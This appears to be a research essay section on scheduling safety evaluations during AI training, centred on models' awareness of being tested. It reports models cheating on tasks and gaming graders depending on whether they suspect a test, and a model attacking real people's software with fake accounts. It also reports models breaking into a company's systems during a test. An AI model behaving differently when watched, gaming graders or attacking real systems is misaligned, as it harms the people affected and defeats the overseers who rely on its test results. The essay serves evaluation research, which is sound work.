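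Anthropic therefore also looks for awareness in its models' activations. cheema (2026) quotes the results for Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of audit transcripts, internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test were connected to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

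Awareness of being tested can make a model look less safe than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions about what an agent should do when it runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, both in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective shifted the results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect objective shifted them substantially in the other.

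A small experiment seems to contradict this, but both results fit the idea that a model's guess about the purpose of a test matters more than its recognition of the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a task on which models tend to cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. However, the line also reveals part of the test's objective, because it tells the model that its behavior is being measured. The experiment covered one environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

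Developers could run this kind of paired test, with and without a line about the objective, at each important checkpoint. If the results differ, the score depends on what the model thinks the test is for. Matching results may mean that the model is consistent, or that it guessed the objective without the line. For a model that suspects a test in 96% of runs, comparing its test results with its behavior during real work is more informative.

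Knowing when awareness of being tested grew would also help settle disputes about finished models. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during an AISI test. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. If the newer models' bad behavior disappeared at a checkpoint that showed no more awareness than the one before, that would suggest better training was the cause.

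Bad behavior in a test still counts as evidence when the model suspects that the situation isn't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The model's stated belief that its targets were simulated is therefore not a reliable reason for a developer to dismiss the attacks.

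### Locating an onset after training

Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of OLMo 3 7B's pretraining would produce about 1,400 checkpoints. If an ability never disappears once it has appeared, a binary search can find the first checkpoint that has it in about eleven tests. Each test halves the number of checkpoints left to search, and 2¹¹ is 2,048, which is more than 1,400.

This method fails if the ability comes and goes. The following numbers are invented, but they have the shape of OLMo 3's stated evaluation awareness:

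| Checkpoints | 1 | 2 to 6 | 7 to 12 | 13 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Base model | SFT | DPO and early RLVR | Late RLVR |
| Stated awareness | 1% | 15% | 4% | 12% |

With a threshold of 10%, the onset is at checkpoint 2. The search starts at checkpoint 8, where the score is below the threshold, so it discards everything earlier. It then tests checkpoints 12 (below), 14 (above) and 13 (above) and returns 13. Halving always finds a point where the score rises past the threshold, but it may not be the first one. If training had ended at checkpoint 12, the final model would have scored below the threshold, and researchers might have concluded that the ability never appeared.

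Researchers can avoid this error if they know how long the ability lasts. If it lasts at least 100 checkpoints each time it appears, testing every 100th checkpoint will find it in at most 14 tests. Repeatedly halving the gap before the first success then locates where it appeared in at most seven more tests, for a total of at most 21. Without that knowledge, researchers might have to test all 1,400 checkpoints.

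### Scheduling tests during training

Searching for when an ability appeared by repeatedly halving the range of checkpoints works only after the run, when all the checkpoints exist. During training, developers can either test the newest checkpoint or wait. Waiting means running fewer tests, but an ability could go unnoticed for longer.

Developers could test at fixed intervals, at the end of each stage, or when an earlier ability appears. To compare these options, suppose that a quick test of earlier ability A takes a twentieth as much compute as a full test of later ability B. The developers run the quick test every 20 checkpoints until A appears at checkpoint 900, then switch to running the full test every 20 checkpoints. They need 45 quick tests, which take as much compute as 2.25 full ones, and 26 full tests.

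| Schedule | Cost in full tests | Worst delay in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Every 100 checkpoints | 14 | 420 billion tokens |
| Every 20 checkpoints | 70 | 84 billion tokens |
| End of each of six stages | 6 | All of pretraining, 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Full tests only after A appears | About 28 | 84 billion tokens if A comes before B |

The trigger has the same worst-case delay as testing every 20 checkpoints, at 40% of the cost, but only if the abilities appear in the expected order, A before B. If B appears at checkpoint 400 and A at 900, B goes unnoticed for 500 checkpoints, or 2.1 trillion tokens. If A never appears, the developers never test for B.

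A fixed testing interval that suits pretraining can skip almost all of post-training, because stages such as SFT use so few tokens. Three tests, one at the end of each stage, would detect the rise in awareness at SFT, its fall at DPO and its return during RLVR. They would not show when awareness grew within RLVR, which developers can extend by weeks.

Evaluation awareness would be a poor trigger for running tests. Heidari and colleagues' probe already worked on OLMo 3's base models, so a trigger based on it would go off before post-training began. Stated awareness fell sharply at DPO, so a developer who stopped testing whenever it was low would have stopped just before it rose again. Triggers are safest when they only add tests to a schedule.

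A reasonable plan for a run like OLMo 3's is to do a full test at the end of each of the six stages, once in the middle of SFT, and every 500 steps of RLVR. With 2,300 steps of RLVR, that makes 11 full tests. The longest delay between tests during RLVR, where awareness seems to grow most steadily, would be 500 steps. Quick tests during pretraining could show when to add more full tests. Long delays matter less in pretraining because hardly anyone uses the model then.

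The compute needed for evaluations depends as much on the size of each test as on the number of tests. If a paired test compares refusal rates near 50%, each version needs about 62 independent responses for an 18-point difference to equal two standard errors. A 3-point difference needs about 2,200. Developers with limited compute can therefore look for large effects of awareness at many checkpoints, but for small ones at only a few.

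### Current rules and company practice

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, calls for some testing before a model is finished. Developers of the most capable models choose "trigger points" in advance, based for example on time, training compute or stage of development. They run lighter tests at each point and a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. Because developers choose the trigger points, any of the schedules above could fit the code.

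OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices match this code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The company still defines and manages the most serious risks through its own Preparedness Framework. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring had a compute overhead of about 20%.

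The clearest public account of timing is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026. A model has to pass a safety review, which covers both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, describes what happens at each:

| Stage | Main protections | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Research, including training | Isolation and monitoring | How easy the model is to monitor |
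| Use by staff | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Beforehand: alignment and ease of monitoring, partly by replaying records of real programming work |
| Public release | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation | Beforehand: more alignment and safety tests, with outside testers for the most capable models |

OpenAI therefore tests mainly when access to a model changes, whereas the stages of OLMo 3 mark changes in training. A model could go through SFT, DPO and months of reinforcement learning before its first review for staff use. OpenAI covers some of this gap by monitoring all of its frontier models' outputs during research, but monitoring for bad behavior won't necessarily reveal whether a model can predict its own behavior. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured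 safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Self-modeling tests would fit well in that documentation.

Anthropic also reviews models before internal use, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). One limitation the report lists for its risk assessment is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

### Whether to test mainly the finished model

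The best argument for focusing evaluations on the finished model is that people will use that version. OLMo 3's evaluation awareness after SFT did not predict its awareness after DPO well, and the same could be true of any behavior that later training changes. Tests of early checkpoints also run into format problems unrelated to the ability being tested. If developers adjust training after every poor result, they may gradually fit the model to the tests, making the tests less informative about the finished version.

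Testing a capable agent is also risky. Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test, and OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. Every test of this kind needs strong isolation as well as computing power.

Running the same tests more often may not reveal much either. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how limited use by the company's own staff revealed new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks, which tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned.

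But the same episode shows that waiting for the finished model is too late, because the failures occurred during internal use. The model that did most of the work in the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a rule covering only released models would not have applied to it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

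Early results can also change what a developer does next. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes preliminary evidence from August that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. That month OpenAI announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the newest model it planned to release. A test of the finished model would have come after that training.

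Self-modeling abilities in particular may be hardest to test in the finished model. If it suspects a test in nearly every run, developers can't easily find out how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. Checkpoints from before this awareness of tests grew provide an imperfect comparison, because other things changed too. 钟 reports that late checkpoints of o3 kept or broke a promise not to use a restricted tool depending on what they believed the grader rewarded. A good score from such a checkpoint could reflect honesty or a correct guess about the grader, and developers can't tell which from the final score alone.

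The finished model should still get the largest and most varied tests. Developers could also run a small set of self-modeling and paired behavioral tests at the end of each training stage, during reinforcement learning, and before staff first use a model. This would add little to the cost of a frontier training run. Outside evaluators could run some of these tests, since OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes work inside the company by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Developers should at least save the checkpoints, because without them they might not be able to trace a suspicious result in the finished model back to the training that caused it.
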